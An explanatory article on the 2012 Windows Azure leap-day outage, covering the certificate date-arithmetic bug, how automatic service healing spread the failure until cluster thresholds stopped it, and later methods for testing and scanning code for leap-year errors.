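# The Windows Azure leap-day outage of February 2012 and its lessons for automated repair

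## What happened to Windows Azure on 29 February 2012?

On 29 February 2012 Windows Azure, Microsoft's public cloud service, suffered two linked outages. An error in date arithmetic stopped new virtual machines from starting. The automatic recovery system treated these failures as signs of broken hardware and re-created the machines on other servers, where they failed again. Microsoft's engineers successfully fixed the error in stages across most of the service, but a different, rushed repair to seven groups of servers disconnected every virtual machine in those groups from the network. The first failure occurred at 4:00 PM Pacific time on 28 February (midnight GMT), and the all-clear came about 34 hours later, at 2:15 AM on 1 March.

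Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from one document, Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012). Bill Laing, the corporate vice president who led Azure's engineers, published it on 9 March. Microsoft renamed the service Microsoft Azure on 3 April 2014, according to its *Upcoming name change for Windows Azure*.

### How Azure ran an application

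Windows Azure customers ran their software on virtual machines (VMs). A VM is a computer implemented in software that runs on a physical server, usually alongside other VMs. *Introducing Windows Azure* (Chappell, 2010), a white paper sponsored by Microsoft, lists five VM sizes, from a share of one processor core to eight whole cores.

Microsoft grouped the servers into clusters of about 1,000, each managed by its own fabric controller, the software that places VMs, monitors server health and starts repairs. Microsoft explained after the outage that this division was partly meant to stop certain kinds of error from spreading beyond the cluster where they began. It did not protect against the date error, because that error was in software that all the application clusters ran.

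Two smaller programs linked the fabric controller to the VMs. The host agent ran on each physical server and reported to the fabric controller. The guest agent ran inside each customer VM and reported to the host agent. Microsoft trusted the host agent but not the guest agent, which sat on the customer's side of the security boundary. TechTarget's *How Azure actually works, courtesy of Mark Russinovich* summarises a 2010 talk in which Russinovich, a Microsoft technical fellow, described this arrangement.

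Suppose a company wanted to run a web shop on two VMs. Its developer uploaded the program and a configuration file giving the number of copies. Microsoft's documentation of this older deployment model describes the steps that followed. A public front end handled the customer's subscription. A second layer chose a pool of machines by location and availability and passed the request to the fabric controller in charge of that pool. The fabric controller found servers with free processor cores and copied the program onto them. For two copies, it looked for servers in separate "fault domains", so that the failure of one rack, for example, would not take down both.

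On each of these servers, the host agent started the VM's operating system. The guest agent then started inside the VM and created a certificate, which it needed to connect to the host agent and which let the host agent send the shop's secrets to the VM in encrypted form. This step failed on leap day. Normally, the guest agent then set up the firewall and local storage and launched the processes that ran the shop's program. Once the program was running, the VM's status changed to "Ready" and the load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic over the copies, began sending visitors to that VM.

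Customers deploy, change, scale and stop their applications through functions that Microsoft calls service management. Applications that are already running do not need these functions. Russinovich said that even if the whole fabric controller failed, the applications it had started would keep running unsupervised. Microsoft could therefore switch off service management during the outage without shutting down its customers' applications.

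### How Azure repaired itself

After launch, the software checked each VM by heartbeat, a brief signal that one program sends to another at short intervals and whose absence counts as a sign of failure. Microsoft's *Heartbeats, Recovery, and the Load Balancer* describes the checks as a chain. The fabric controller checked the host agent, the host agent checked the guest agent, and the guest agent checked the processes that ran the customer's program. Slides from Microsoft (2012), dated August of that year, match each kind of fault with an automatic response:

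| Fault | How the system detected it | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the application crashes | The guest agent monitors the program and registers its end | Restart the program |
| The VM or its guest agent crashes | The guest agent's heartbeats stop reaching the host agent | Restart the VM and the program in it |
| The server's operating system or host agent crashes | The host agent's heartbeats stop reaching the fabric controller | Try to recover the server; move its work to other servers |
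| The server's hardware develops a fault | The host agent reports it to the fabric controller | Move the work to other servers; mark the server "out for repair" |

Service healing is the automatic re-creation of a failed server's VMs on other servers. Microsoft's *Service healing auto recovery of virtual machines*, from about three years after the outage, describes the sequence. The fabric controller first reboots a server that fails several health checks in a row. If the server does not recover in time, the fabric controller re-creates its VMs on healthy servers, and the suspect server goes for diagnosis and perhaps back to its manufacturer. If a VM misses heartbeats, the system waits up to ten minutes before acting, because a healthy VM under heavy load can miss a few. Microsoft warned that it might adjust these intervals.

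The scheme works well when a fault is confined to one server. If a disk fails, the VMs start afresh on other servers, and a customer with two copies of an application may notice little. Chappell stresses that the fabric controller always assumed at least two running copies, so that it could shut one down for updates, and calls a single copy "usually a bad idea". The scheme works poorly when the fault is in software that every new VM needs to start, because moving the VM to a healthy server produces the same failure there. A second copy then gives only limited protection.

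### Which services failed

Microsoft called the event a partial outage. It struck Compute, the service that runs customers' VMs, and four services that depended on Compute:

- Access Control, which handles sign-in for applications;
- Service Bus, which passes messages between applications;
- the SQL Azure Portal, a website for administering databases; and
- Data Sync, which keeps copies of a database in step.

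Storage and the SQL Azure database service itself stayed up. Storage kept running because its clusters had no guest agents, so nothing in them tried to create the faulty certificate. Microsoft did not explain why SQL Azure stayed up.

That day's status messages listed more affected services than Laing did. Redmond Channel Partner's *Outages Hit Windows Azure; Microsoft Blames Leap Year (UPDATED)* (2012) also reports problems with the Azure Marketplace, SQL Azure Reporting and the portal for Access Control and Caching.

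During the first hours, some Compute applications lost one VM and others lost several, but most applications with more than one VM stayed available at reduced capacity. Microsoft's *Windows Azure Service Disruption on February 29, 2012* (2012), by an employee who was also an affected user, likewise notes that most existing applications continued to run. The second outage disconnected every VM in the seven clusters, including VMs that had been healthy until then. Those clusters also housed major parts of Access Control and Service Bus, so an application with healthy VMs in another cluster could still fail if it relied on either service.

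### What customers experienced

The widest effect was the loss of service management. Microsoft disabled it in all clusters worldwide at 6:55 PM on 28 February, a step it had never taken before, and announced at 5:23 AM the next day that it was back in most of them. For about ten and a half hours, customers everywhere could not deploy, update, scale or stop their applications, even healthy ones. Some waited much longer. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft Azure cloud platform back after leap year outage* (2012) reported that at 15:00 GMT on 1 March the status page still carried a warning of long delays for a small number of customers in the South Central US region.

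The best-known service affected was CloudStore, an online catalogue from which British public bodies could choose cloud services. The government had opened it only ten days earlier, with some 1,700 services from nearly 300 bids, according to its notice *CloudStore opens for business* (2012). At 12:22 PM GMT on 29 February, its team tweeted that a "power outage on Microsoft Azure" had taken the site down (quoted in Information Age). There had been no power failure, as ITPro's *Windows Azure failed the leap year test* pointed out the next day. Microsoft got the site running again by moving it to "a different azure install", according to a later tweet quoted in Silicon UK's *Windows Azure Leap-Year Glitch Takes Down G-Cloud* (2012). Tech Monitor (2012) reported that the site was back by 4:50 PM, while Information Age reported that it returned at 5:40 PM. The team's first tweet came about an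 hour and a half after the faulty repair went out, which suggests that the second outage, rather than the date error itself, took CloudStore down.

The Windows Azure Service Dashboard, Microsoft's public status page, often failed to load during the outage. Kyle Hilgendorf, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, could reach it on only 25 to 30 per cent of attempts. Hilgendorf argued in *Microsoft Azure outage lessons* (2012) that a provider must host its status page independently of the cloud it reports on. Microsoft's dashboard partly met this standard. Microsoft said it ran on two separate infrastructures, Azure and Microsoft.com, with copies in several regions, but still faltered because of exceptional traffic and the switching between systems.

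When the page did load, it listed more than 60 services region by region without a summary, and Laing conceded that the hourly updates were often generic or repetitive. One customer wrote that their deployed applications were not responding, although the dashboard read "Deployed applications will continue to run." Others told Hilgendorf that their VMs counted as running but had become too slow to use, a failure that uptime does not measure. With so little information online, many people telephoned instead, and Schwartz describes jammed support lines in *Microsoft Promises Better Communication After Azure Leap Day Outage*. One user feared that their company had lost two prospective clients who were testing its system that day.

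Microsoft at first offered only the compensation in its contracts. According to The Register's *Microsoft stumps up titsup Azure cloud compo* (7 March 2012), a Compute customer received a 10 per cent credit if availability over the month fell below 99.95 per cent, and 25 per cent if it fell below 99 per cent. In a 29-day month, those limits correspond to about 21 minutes and seven hours of downtime. On 9 March, Microsoft gave every customer of Compute, Access Control, Service Bus and Caching a 33 per cent credit for the affected billing period, whether or not the outage had disrupted their service. Customers therefore did not have to prove downtime, which would have been awkward for anyone whose VMs had been running but unusable.

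### What the evidence consists of

Laing issued three statements, which differ considerably in what they disclose. The first, *Windows Azure Service Disruption Update* (Laing, 2012), appeared on the afternoon of 29 February. It attributed the outage to a time calculation that was wrong for the leap year and reported that Microsoft had restored service to most customers by 2:57 AM. It mentioned continuing problems in "some sub-regions" but did not explain that a repair had caused a second outage, which began ten minutes before the reported recovery time. The second, *Windows Azure Service Disruption Resolved*, gave the all-clear and promised a root-cause analysis within ten days. The third, dated 9 March, provided that analysis and openly described the failed repair, including the test that should have caught it.

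Records from the day support parts of Laing's later account. Sechrist (2012), in *Microsoft Azure Global Outage Continues*, copied out the dashboard's messages hour by hour. The first public notice appeared at 1:45 AM GMT, an hour and three quarters after the first failures, and within a few more hours Microsoft had posted a diagnosis of a certificate problem triggered on 29 February. Shorter figures for the outage circulate because some press reports did not count from the first failed VM to the final all-clear. The Register wrote of more than nine hours, and Rossi, in *Azure outage triggered by leap day, Microsoft thinks*, of up to 23.

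None of these outside records describes how the recovery system worked internally. Laing's account is almost the only source for that, and it comes from the company responsible. Laing is candid about mistakes, but he omits three things a reader would need to check his account. The first is the cluster threshold, the number of servers judged faulty at which automatic healing stops across a cluster. The second is the number of servers the failure affected. Seven clusters of about 1,000 servers suggest a total of roughly 7,000 in the second outage, but no similar estimate is possible for the first. The third is the code, so the exact form of the date error is known only from Laing's prose description.

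## How did a date calculation stop virtual machines from starting?

A guest agent that started for the first time on 29 February 2012 tried to create a certificate that would expire on 29 February 2013. That date does not exist, so the attempt failed, and the agent shut down before contacting the host agent.

### What the transfer certificate was for

In the earlier web shop example, the secrets that a host agent sent to a VM could include the private key for the shop's HTTPS certificate, which lets browsers connect to the shop securely. Microsoft used the transfer certificate to keep such secrets encrypted whenever they crossed a physical or virtual network.

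The method relies on a pair of keys. Anyone who has the public key can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. A certificate is a file that contains a public key and the dates between which it is valid. In a new VM, the exchange ran as follows:

1. The guest agent created the keys and the transfer certificate.
2. It gave the host agent the public key and kept the private key inside the VM.
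3. The host agent encrypted the application's secrets with the public key and sent them to the VM.
4. The guest agent decrypted them with the private key.

On leap day the exchange stopped at step 1, and the guest agent exited without reporting an error. The host agent received no signal, and after three such attempts it classified the problem as a server hardware fault.

According to Microsoft, the fault was that VMs could not create new certificates, not that an old one had expired. This contradicts some earlier press coverage, such as Silicon UK's *Lessons Must Be Learned From Azure's Leap Year Glitch*, which blamed a certificate on a server in Ireland that had expired at midnight on 28 February.

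### The error in the calculation

Each transfer certificate was meant to last one year, starting at midnight UTC on the day the guest agent created it. The guest agent calculated the end date by adding one to the year and keeping the month and day the same.

Adding one to the year gives a real date on 1,460 of the 1,461 days in a four-year cycle. A certificate created on 28 February 2012 would run to 28 February 2013. The exception is 29 February, which has no counterpart in the following year, so the error could do harm for only 24 hours. Even without a fix, guest agents could have created certificates again from 4:00 PM Pacific time on 29 February. Microsoft gave the all-clear about ten hours later because its staff were still restoring servers by hand.

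Because Microsoft did not publish its code, the versions in circulation are reconstructions, and so is this one, in the programming language Python:

```python
from datetime import date, timedelta

start = date(2012, 2, 29)

# Faulty: add one to the year, keep the month and the day
end = date(start.year + 1, start.month, start.day)   # stops with an error

# Correct: if the new date does not exist, use 28 February
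try:
    end = start.replace(year=start.year + 1)
except ValueError:
    end = date(start.year + 1, 2, 28)                # 28 February 2013

# Correct: add a fixed number of days
end = start + timedelta(days=365)                    # 28 February 2013
```

A programmer could equally choose 1 March in the second version. The methods give these results for two starting dates:

| Method | From 29 February 2012 | From 1 March 2011 |
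|---|---|---|
| Add one to the year | Error | 1 March 2012 |
| Add one to the year; if necessary, move back to 28 February | 28 February 2013 | 1 March 2012 |
| Add one to the year; if necessary, move on to 1 March | 1 March 2013 | 1 March 2012 |
| Add 365 days | 28 February 2013 | 29 February 2012 |

Moving back to 28 February is the more common convention. In *DateSAT*, Cui, Tiwari and Padhye (2026) found it in widely used date libraries for Java, Python, JavaScript and Rust, and in two popular database systems.

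Adding 365 days to a date always produces a valid date, but the result falls a day short of a calendar year if the period includes a 29 February. The missing day hardly matters for a certificate. Johnson-Pint (2020), in *It's 2020. Is your code ready for leap day?*, accepts the method for expiry dates but rejects it for people's ages and financial reports. Microsoft later used a fixed number of days in its guest agent for Linux, which creates a similar certificate with a life of 730 days and logs an error if the attempt fails (Microsoft, *cryptutil.py*). That agent is separate software, so its code is not evidence of how engineers corrected the 2012 agent.

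The faulty version behaves differently depending on the language. Python and C# stop at the line with the mistake. JavaScript's older date functions silently move on to 1 March. If the guest agent had done the same, its certificates would have lasted one day longer and probably nobody would have noticed. In C++ on Windows, the usual date structure stores the year, month and day as separate numbers and accepts any combination. The failure comes later, when another function tries to use the date. Microsoft's *Is your code ready for the leap year?* (2016) calls it "extremely common" for programmers not to check whether that function succeeded. Laing's description resembles the C++ case, since the guest agent first set the impossible date and then failed to create the certificate, but it does not establish which language Microsoft used.

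This mistake is common in code that creates certificates, because each certificate needs an end date, which programs usually calculate from the current date. On leap day 2024, the certificate generator in Phoenix, a toolkit for building websites, tried to set an expiry date of 29 February 2025. A leap-year error in certificate-generating code also prevented new customers of Teller, a financial data service, from downloading a certificate they needed. Both cases appear in Johnson-Pint's *List of 2024 Leap Day Bugs* (Code of Matt, 2024).

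### Which machines needed a new certificate

Four events made a guest agent create a new transfer certificate:

- a customer deployed a new application;
- a customer added VMs to an existing application;
- a deployment updated the operating system of its VMs; or
- service healing re-created a VM on another server.

VMs that were already running already had their certificates, so most applications kept working through the first hours. Storage clusters had no guest agents, so they never ran the date calculation.

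Customers could have postponed the first two events if they had known about the problem, but service healing was automatic. Microsoft was also installing a new version of its platform software in many clusters that day, so guest agents in those clusters hit the error immediately.

### Why other regions offered no protection

The date error could affect every Azure region at once, because the guest agents took the date from UTC, the common reference time, and midnight UTC came at the same moment everywhere. Cloud providers spread their data centres over several regions so that a fire, a power cut or a broken network link in one leaves the others working, but this protects only against local failures.

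Steve Newman, the founder of the software company Scalyr, argued in a 2012 blog post, which now appears as SentinelOne's *The Azure Outage*, that the calendar can be a single point of failure, meaning a part whose failure alone can bring down the whole system. Engineers duplicate power supplies, servers and data centres to avoid such points, but all the copies share one calendar, which can't be duplicated. Newman contrasted this with an outage at Amazon's cloud in April 2011. Zones that were supposed to be independent within one Amazon region turned out to share control servers, but Amazon's other regions had their own and kept running.

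Servers could run on local time, so that regions would reach leap day one after another. Newman thought this would cause more trouble than it saved and would spread the failures over a few hours at best. An accident at two aluminium smelters supports that view. At midnight on 31 December 1996, the 366th day of the year, all 660 process-control computers at Tiwai Point in New Zealand stopped. The same program failed at the Bell Bay smelter in Tasmania two hours later, when midnight arrived there. *Happy Leap Day!* (Gergely, 2024) quotes a news report that staff at Tiwai Point did not restore normal production until mid-afternoon, too late to help Bell Bay. Azure's engineers needed more than two and a half hours to identify their error and about ten to get a tested correction running in a first production cluster. A short delay between regions would have warned the later ones, but engineers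 would not have had time to finish a repair before those regions failed too.

Newman also advised against major changes on leap day. The failure spread more slowly through clusters that were not being updated, so a freeze on Microsoft's own software updates would have slowed it. The freeze would not have prevented the failure, because customers' deployments and service healing would still have created new VMs.

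### How programmers find such errors today

Microsoft promised better tests for date errors after the outage. Ordinary tests tend to miss these errors because they run on days that don't trigger them. Code of Matt's *On the Life Cycle of a Leap Year Bug* describes how faulty code can work for years while other teams copy it into their own services and its original developer moves on. Many services then fail together on leap day. If nothing uses the faulty code that day, the error stays hidden for another four years.

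A test cluster with its clock set several days ahead would reach leap day before the customers did. Newman considered this and judged it a lot of work to maintain. Microsoft later raised more specific objections. Kerberos, a common system for verifying users and computers, by default rejects a machine whose clock is more than five minutes off. Security certificates may count as expired, and a logging service may discard records that seem to come from the future. Johnson-Pint reports that after considerable research, Microsoft concluded that the method suits only a single machine running in isolation.

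More recent work has extended it somewhat. The replay system in *ProgramDistill* (2026) shifts the clocks of a web application's server, interpreter, database and browser by the same amount, so that they agree. It does this partly with libfaketime, a tool that changes the time a program reads. According to *Themis* (2026), a paper on testing file systems, libfaketime does not affect the timestamps the core of the operating system writes to disk, and a full test needs a virtual clock for the entire machine. Neither approach covers a worldwide cloud whose parts depend on outside services.

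A simple test would probably have exposed the 2012 error. The guest agent created its certificate before it contacted any other component, so one isolated VM with its clock set to 29 February should have been enough.

Microsoft's preferred method is to test the code with a fake clock, without changing the machine's own. The programmer writes the code to get the time from a replaceable component, which returns the real time in normal use and whatever date the tester chooses in a test. A test can then supply 29 February 2020 and check that "one year from today" comes out as 28 February 2021. This takes a fraction of a second on any day of the year, but it works only if someone thinks to test that date and no part of the code bypasses the component to read the real clock.

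Tools can also search code for the faulty pattern without running the program. In 2016 Microsoft knew of none that could find leap-year errors. Before leap day 2020, a small team in Azure scanned tens of thousands of the company's code repositories, and thousands of engineers examined the results. Many matches were harmless, such as code that added a year to a date that was always the first of a month.

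CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning tool, now has public checks for this mistake. GitHub's *Year field changed using an arithmetic operation without checking for leap year* covers C and C++, and its *Unsafe year argument for 'DateTime' constructor* covers C#. The corrected example on the C# page avoids producing an impossible date but sets the end date a year in the past instead of a year ahead. False alarms remain a problem. GitHub reworked the C and C++ check in March 2026 because of "large numbers of false positive results", according to its *CodeQL 2.24.3* (2026). GitHub's *Arithmetic operation assumes 365 days per year* flags the fixed-days method, which is acceptable for many certificates.

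Scanning is still reasonable, because date errors tend to be small and local. In *It's About Time*, Tiwari, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 151 date and time bugs in open-source Python projects. Time zones were the most common cause, but a majority of the bugs involved an incorrectly constructed date or time, as in the Azure outage. Most lay within a single function and could be fixed with a few lines of simple changes.

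In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that should always hold, and a tool tries many random inputs to find an exception. This method would suit the 2012 error because a tool that draws 10,000 dates uniformly at random from a four-year cycle has about a 99.9 per cent chance of including 29 February.

Random tests can miss subtler errors. Cui and colleagues tested two functions, both written by ChatGPT, meant to decide whether an event falls within 18 months of a given date. Ten thousand random pairs of dates revealed no difference between them. Yet the functions disagree about 31 March 2025 and 30 September 2026, because 18 months after the first date would be 31 September, which does not exist. One function rounds this down to 30 September and places the event outside the window, while the other counts whole months and places it inside. The researchers' tool, which turns calendar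 rules into equations and searches for dates that satisfy them, found a counterexample in 0.023 seconds. The maintainers of Hypothesis, a widely used property-based testing library for Python, and of the code-analysis tool CrossHair have begun adding its methods to their tools.

AI agents can now propose the rules as well as run the tests. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 examine 100 Python packages, including the standard date module. The agent produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56, and the researchers judged 56 per cent of a sample of 50 to be valid. One report said that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The package's maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function supports more than one calendar, but agreed that its behaviour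 was confusing.

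## How did automatic recovery spread the failure, and what stopped it?

The date error by itself affected only VMs that were starting for the first time. It reached healthy, running VMs because Azure's recovery system wrongly classified the failures as hardware faults, removed every VM from the affected servers and started them as new VMs on other servers. A built-in limit on the number of faulty servers in a cluster stopped this process in the clusters that reached the limit.

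### The three-timeout rule

Microsoft's account of 9 March sets out what happened when a VM's guest agent did not make contact:

1. The host agent started the VM and waited 25 minutes for the guest agent to connect.
2. If the guest agent did not connect, the host agent reinstalled the VM's operating system, restarted the VM and waited again.
3. After three timeouts in a row by a clean VM, meaning one that had run no customer code, the host agent reported to the fabric controller that the server was faulty.
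4. The fabric controller put the server in a state called Human Investigate, which marked it for a person to examine.
5. The fabric controller re-created the server's VMs on other servers.

Three timeouts take 75 minutes. A guest agent's first step was to create the certificate. On leap day that step failed and the guest agent shut down, so the host agent spent most of the 75 minutes waiting for a program that was no longer running.

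Microsoft's 2011 slide deck *Inside Windows Azure* already listed the 25-minute limit, the longest of the fixed time limits. The limit was ten minutes for a guest agent that had connected and then stopped responding, and the load balancer's limit was 30 seconds. Microsoft probably allowed more time for a first start because a new VM has to load its operating system before the guest agent can run. With a short limit, the host agent would keep wiping VMs that were only slow to start.

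### Why the software blamed the hardware

The rule worked by elimination. Its designers assumed that a guest agent on a sound server would report an error if something went wrong, so repeated silence from a clean VM had to mean bad hardware. The rule covered some of the possible causes well and others not at all:

| Possible cause of three silent timeouts | Did the rule exclude it? |
|---|---|
| The customer's program | Yes: it had not run |
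| A temporary delay, such as a busy server | Mostly: the host agent waited 25 minutes, three times |
| A guest agent error that the agent could report | Yes: no report arrived |
| A guest agent error that stopped the agent before it could report | No |
| A defect in the operating system copied to every new VM | No |
| Faulty server hardware | No: this was the rule's conclusion |

The clean-VM condition was sensible because a customer's program can crash or overload a VM. Without the condition, one customer's bad code could have caused a server that other customers were using to be treated as faulty. But the condition offered no protection on leap day. A new VM that hit the date error was always clean, since its guest agent failed before launching the customer's program.

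The weak point was the rule's assumption that the guest agent would report any fault in its own software. The agent needed a transfer certificate to open the connection for reporting errors, so when a fault in its first step left it without one, it could not report the failure. The rule therefore treated the agent's software as sound.

Retrying did not help either. It can distinguish temporary faults from lasting ones, but a broken server and a broken guest agent are both lasting faults. If temporary problems made one start in a hundred time out, and each attempt were independent, three timeouts in a row would occur once in a million starts. But when the host agent retries the same software on the same server, either lasting fault makes all three attempts time out.

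Starting a clean VM on a second server can show whether the first server or the software is broken, because a software fault would make the VM fail there too. Service healing in effect ran this test every time it re-created a VM on leap day, and each result pointed to the software. But the host agent on the second server applied the same three-timeout rule and treated that server as faulty too.

The host agent also had evidence from the other VMs on the same server. The 2011 slides show a server with four VMs, each with its own guest agent, and a heartbeat interval of five seconds. VMs that had started before midnight UTC were still sending heartbeats normally. This made a general hardware fault less likely, although a bad patch of memory might still have affected only one VM. The rule, as Microsoft describes it, did not use these heartbeats.

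Microsoft conceded in the same account that the fabric controller had wrongly assumed a hardware fault. The company promised to distinguish guest agent faults from hardware faults and to isolate them before they could spread.

### How Human Investigate passed the failure on

When the fabric controller put a server in the Human Investigate state, it also started service healing for every VM assigned to that server, without waiting for a person to investigate. The server would be empty by the time someone examined it.

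For example, a VM might have been running a web shop since January with a valid certificate. At 4:00 PM Pacific time on 28 February, another customer's new VM started on the same server and failed. At 5:15 PM the fabric controller put the server in the Human Investigate state and re-created both VMs elsewhere. The shop's VM now had a newly installed operating system, so its guest agent started for the first time and hit the date error. The shop lost that copy of its application, and its new server was now on course for Human Investigate too.

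The design suited the faults its designers had in mind, such as a failing power supply, when customers want their VMs moved off the server at once, without waiting for someone to inspect it. The mistake was applying the same response when the only symptom was one VM that would not start.

Microsoft's description of the heartbeat checks includes a narrower response, which is to restart only the silent VM on a new server and leave the others where they are. On leap day that VM would have failed again, and the system might eventually have treated each new host as possibly faulty, but the healthy VMs would have kept running.

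Microsoft kept the link between Human Investigate and moving VMs. In *Optimizing Waiting Thresholds Within A State Machine*, Pandey, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe the state in much the same way six years later. The fabric controller hands the server to the data centre's manager, and the server's VMs move to another server. A newer Microsoft system, presented in *Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), predicts whether rebooting a server or moving its VMs to other servers will cause less downtime. If a server fails repeatedly within a short period, a fixed rule can override the prediction, move the VMs and close the server to new ones until human operators have investigated.

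The newer system, though, acts when the controller has lost contact with the whole server, which is much stronger evidence of a faulty server than one unresponsive VM. It also runs diagnostic checks before choosing a response. Unlike service healing in 2012, which restarted the VM from the beginning, it can use live migration, which copies a running VM's memory to another server and resumes it there. A VM moved this way on leap day would probably have survived, because its guest agent would have kept the existing certificate.

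*Azure Automated Virtual Machine Recovery* (Baranda, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence in Azure today. The system diagnoses the fault first, then tries the least disruptive remedy. It may move VMs after a hardware failure, but only restart the affected service after a software fault.

### A worked example of the spread

A simple model shows how quickly the failure could grow. The cluster size and the 75-minute interval come from Microsoft's account. The other assumptions are for illustration:

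- The cluster has 1,000 servers, each with three healthy VMs and room for one more.
- One customer starts one new VM at 4:00 PM Pacific time.
- When a server enters Human Investigate, its four VMs go to four different healthy servers.
- Re-creating a VM takes no time, so each wave of failures follows the last by exactly 75 minutes.
- The cluster has no threshold, and nobody intervenes.

| Wave | Pacific time | Servers newly in Human Investigate | Total | Originally healthy VMs on those servers |
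|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5:15 PM | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 6:30 PM | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 7:45 PM | 16 | 21 | 63 |
| 4 | 9:00 PM | 64 | 85 | 255 |
| 5 | 10:15 PM | 256 | 341 | 1,023 |
| 6 | 11:30 PM | 659 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The total number of failed servers after *n* waves is (4ⁿ − 1) / 3, until the cluster runs out of servers. In the fifth wave, 256 servers fail with 1,024 VMs on them, leaving 659 servers to host those VMs. Every remaining server receives a VM that cannot start, and the whole cluster is in Human Investigate seven and a half hours after one customer started one VM.

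This growth comes from moving the healthy VMs. If the fabric controller had moved only the VM that failed to start, each wave would have added one server, for a total of six by 11:30 PM. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on the number of VMs per server. With two VMs on each failing server, 63 servers would be in Human Investigate after six waves, while with eight, the whole cluster would be in that state after five. Azure offered VMs of different sizes, so the real rate must have varied from server to server.

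The model overstates the spread in one way, because a real fabric controller might place several VMs from a failed server on the same new host. It understates the spread in another, because a busy cluster would start with more than one new VM.

Now suppose the cluster stops healing once 50 servers are in Human Investigate. The total passes 50 in the fourth wave, at 9:00 PM. If the fabric controller counts all 64 new failures before it moves any of their VMs, the spread ends with 85 servers in Human Investigate, and the other 915 never receive a faulty VM.

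### What the cluster threshold did

When the number of servers in Human Investigate reached a limit, which Microsoft has not disclosed, the fabric controller stopped automatic healing and its own software updates throughout the cluster. Microsoft compares this to putting the whole cluster in Human Investigate. However, putting a single server in that state triggered further automatic action, while the cluster-wide halt stopped that action and left the next step to the operators.

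The cluster was then degraded but stable. Failed VMs stayed down, and healthy VMs kept running on servers that had not been marked as broken. Because healing had stopped, those running VMs were no longer at risk of being restarted with a faulty guest agent.

Switching off healing also meant that if a disk really did fail, the fabric controller would not re-create the VMs that had depended on it. This makes the threshold hard to choose. Servers share racks, and Pandey and colleagues note that each rack has its own power unit and network switch. If a rack held 40 servers, a threshold of 30 would switch off healing whenever a rack lost power, just when customers needed it. Healing would continue through several such power losses if the threshold were 300, but a software fault could then disable almost a third of the cluster before healing stopped.

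Steve Newman, in a post now on SentinelOne's site, called the threshold an excellent defensive measure and thought that all of Azure might have gone down without it. The worked example supports this for a single cluster, if nobody intervened. Microsoft's engineers identified the bug at 6:38 PM and could presumably have turned off healing by hand after that. The threshold mattered most before then, while nobody knew the cause.

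*Failure Recovery*, a 2013 Microsoft Research paper by Guo, McDirmid and colleagues, uses the outage as an example of recovery that does more harm than the original fault, but it leaves out the threshold and describes the spread as continuing "ad infinitum". The timing alone is evidence against that description. The date error could not put any server into Human Investigate before 5:15 PM, and no server that received a re-created VM could follow before 6:30 PM. By 6:38 PM, when the engineers found the bug, service healing could have spread the failure at most one step beyond the servers where it began.

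The only published figure for the extent of the first outage comes from Microsoft's status page. According to Sechrist, the company reported at 9:00 PM Pacific time that it had kept the incident from spreading further and that fewer than 3.8 per cent of hosted services were affected. Redmond Channel Partner gives the same figure, but from the same page, so it is not independent confirmation. The percentage counts customers' services, which could each have many VMs, rather than failed servers. The figure is consistent with a limited failure, but it is not enough to determine how much the threshold helped. By then Microsoft had also disabled service management worldwide, which prevented customers from starting new VMs.

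No threshold limited the later repair of seven clusters, and it affected a much larger share of customers in some regions. Sechrist reports that it affected 37 per cent of hosted services in North Europe and 28 per cent in South Central US. These percentages are regional, so comparing them directly with the earlier figure would overstate the difference.

### Why clusters in the middle of an update stopped first

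According to Microsoft, the clusters receiving new platform software, including a new guest agent, reached their thresholds at 5:15 PM, "precisely 75 minutes" after the first failures. They could not have reached them sooner, because a guest agent that started even a minute before midnight UTC would have created a valid certificate.

In these clusters, the update started new guest agents on many servers at about the same time, so their VMs all reached the third timeout together. This first wave of failures was enough to reach the threshold, even without service healing spreading the failure.

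Azure's update method helps explain how so many servers could be involved at once. Azure divided the copies of each application into groups called update domains and updated one group at a time, so some copies always stayed available. Servers whose VMs fell into compatible groups could restart together, and the 2011 slides show how arranging VMs well could double the speed of updates to the servers' operating system. If Azure could update a tenth of a 1,000-server cluster at a time, 100 servers would start new guest agents together, twice the threshold of 50 assumed above.

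Clusters that were not being updated had only their usual small number of new VMs, from customers' deployments and from the healing of servers with real faults. Microsoft reports that the bug spread more slowly through these clusters but does not say how many of them reached their thresholds.

The update thus made the failure worse in some clusters but also revealed it sooner, because alarms from the updating clusters alerted the operations staff. In the worked example, a quiet cluster that started with one new VM would not have passed a threshold of 50 until 9:00 PM. If it had started with ten new VMs on ten different servers, it would have reached 50 at 6:30 PM, still 75 minutes after the actual alarm.

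Microsoft describes no automatic count of failures across clusters. A cluster with few failures therefore kept running automatic recovery after others had stopped, until it reached its own threshold or a person intervened.

### What the 75-minute delay cost

The threshold limited how many servers could fail, but it did not help anyone notice the problem sooner. It counted only servers already in the Human Investigate state, and the first server could not enter that state until its VM had timed out three times. In a statement quoted by Redmond Channel Partner, Laing said operations staff became aware of the problem at 5:45 PM, half an hour after the threshold took effect.

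Microsoft said it wanted to improve the long timeout and promised to classify errors better, so that failures like this one would raise an alert quickly. Shortening the timeout without also limiting the total number of failures would have been risky, because the 25-minute wait delayed the alarm but also slowed the spread. With a timeout of five minutes, each wave in the worked example would take 15 minutes, and without a threshold the whole cluster would be in Human Investigate after an hour and a half. Microsoft's engineers needed 83 minutes from the alarm to find the bug, so even with an alarm after the first 15 minutes they would have been too late. A threshold of 50 would have stopped the spread after an hour.

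Engineers can calculate how long to wait for a single server. Pandey and colleagues did so for servers that had stopped responding to the fabric controller, which Azure at that time rebooted after ten minutes. If the server recovers by itself before the limit, the downtime is simply the time it took. If not, the downtime is the whole waiting period plus the time a reboot takes. For the kind of recovery pattern they saw across Azure, in which a server becomes less likely to recover the longer it has been silent, average downtime is lowest when

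f(τ) / P(T > τ) = 1 / C

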